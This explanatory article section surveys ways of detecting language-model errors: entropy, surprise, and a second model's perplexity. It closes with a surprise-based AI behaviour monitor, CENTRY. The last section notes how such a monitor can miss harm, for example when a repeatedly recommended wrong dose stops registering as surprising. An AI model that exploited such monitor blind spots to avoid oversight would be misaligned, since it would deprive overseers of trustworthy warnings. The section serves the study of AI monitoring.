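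To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to push them towards correct answers. This reduced errors by up to 22% where the model seemed to know the answer, and by less than 8% where it didn't. Some methods for reducing errors worked well on average but did disproportionately badly on confident errors. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to recognise confident errors, did 1% to 5% better than the general methods. Like a loss predictor, such a probe needs examples of past errors.

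Other studies find similar limits to uncertainty as a warning signal. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) reports that errors caused by false information stored in the model usually come with low uncertainty, and recommends adding methods that look facts up or correct the stored information. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) finds that the entropy signal reverses on questions about citations. It also notes that an honest "I don't know" has low entropy, so training a model to be more honest can make entropy a worse detector of dishonest answers.

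The model's surprise at its own answer can also miss errors. If the model assigns a probability of 95% to a wrong date, its surprise at that date is only 0.05 nats.

Surprise at the correct answer can reveal a confident error, but measuring it requires knowing that answer, and its average can still mislead. Suppose one model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and always has 80% confidence, while another is right on 85% and always has 99% confidence. The second model makes fewer mistakes, but its average surprise is higher, at 0.70 nats compared with 0.50. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reported this pattern among versions of a model saved during training. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities (the exponential of average surprise) and one of the lowest entropies.

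### Surprise from a second model

An answer can have high surprise under a second model even when the model that wrote it had high confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026) give an example in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. Llama-3-8B answers with high confidence that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941. Given the question and the answer, Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 2%, the surprise would be 3.9 nats.

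The signal is the second model's perplexity on the answer:

$$\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the answer's tokens, and $p_v$ is the second model's forecast. The second model only reads, which is much cheaper than writing. The signal needs no correct answers, and it arrives after the first model has responded but before anyone has to act on the response.

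Gorbett and Jana compared it with the first model's entropy and with the second model's entropy as it reads the answer. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers for some of their model pairs.

| Task | Model that answers | Model that reads | First model's entropy | Second model's surprise | Second model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | OLMo-7B | Qwen-7B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
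| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Qwen-0.5B | Qwen-7B | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Trivia with a source text | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Trivia with a source text | Llama-1B | Qwen-7B | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Trivia from memory | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Trivia from memory | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Llama-1B | Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

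On multiple-choice questions, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73 over all pairs, against 0.59 for the first model's entropy, and it did better in 12 of 15 pairs. The strongest evidence is in the first row, where OLMo's entropy was no better than guessing, so the second model's surprise can hardly have been duplicating it. Surprise also clearly beat the second model's own entropy, so the benefit didn't come simply from having another model.

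The results on trivia were less consistent. The first model's entropy beat the second model's surprise in three of the four trivia rows, probably because a correct free-text answer can take many forms, and both unexpected wording and wrong facts raise surprise. The main results are for each signal separately, so they don't show how much surprise adds when entropy already works fairly well, as it does on trivia.

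On multiple-choice questions, Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation between the AUROC and the difference in accuracy between the two models (0.11, p = 0.72), which suggests that the second model's surprise doesn't detect errors just because that model knows more than the first. Checking whether the second model would give the same answer detected errors better than surprise did, but that model then has to write an answer, which they estimate takes 10 to 100 times as much computation. All of their models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger systems in wide use.

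Two models that share a misconception will also share the error, and neither will assign it a low likelihood. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) hints that this could be common. It used one language model to score the likelihood of mistaken steps in mathematical solutions. Mistaken steps written by language models had an average likelihood of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for those written by students, and two other scoring models also rated the language models' mistakes as more likely. A surprise detector that works well on students' mistakes may therefore miss many of a model's. This comparison covers only mistaken steps, so it doesn't show how well surprise separates a model's wrong steps from its right ones.

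### Unexpected and harmful are different things

Surprise can also be used to monitor an AI system's behaviour instead of its individual answers. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a theoretical framework in which a monitor predicts each interaction between an AI system and its surroundings, then computes how surprising the outcome was. They warn that this surprise is "not itself a risk label", because unexpected behaviour may be harmless and harmful behaviour may be expected. For example, an assistant that suddenly answers in verse produces high surprise even if the answer is harmless. If an assistant has recommended the same wrong dose for a month, another such recommendation produces little surprise, and the surprise falls further with each repetition if the monitor keeps learning from the assistant's behaviour.

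CENTRY therefore updates its estimates of the risk from the system's data, hardware and model after every interaction, whether or not surprise is high. It uses those estimates to choose any restriction. High surprise only marks an interaction for closer investigation.

The framework doesn't fully separate the two, though. The objective it uses to learn which restrictions to apply penalises expected future surprise as well as risk and cost. Unless a user sets the weight on surprise to zero, the monitor gets some reward for making the system more predictable, even where the unpredictable behaviour does no harm.
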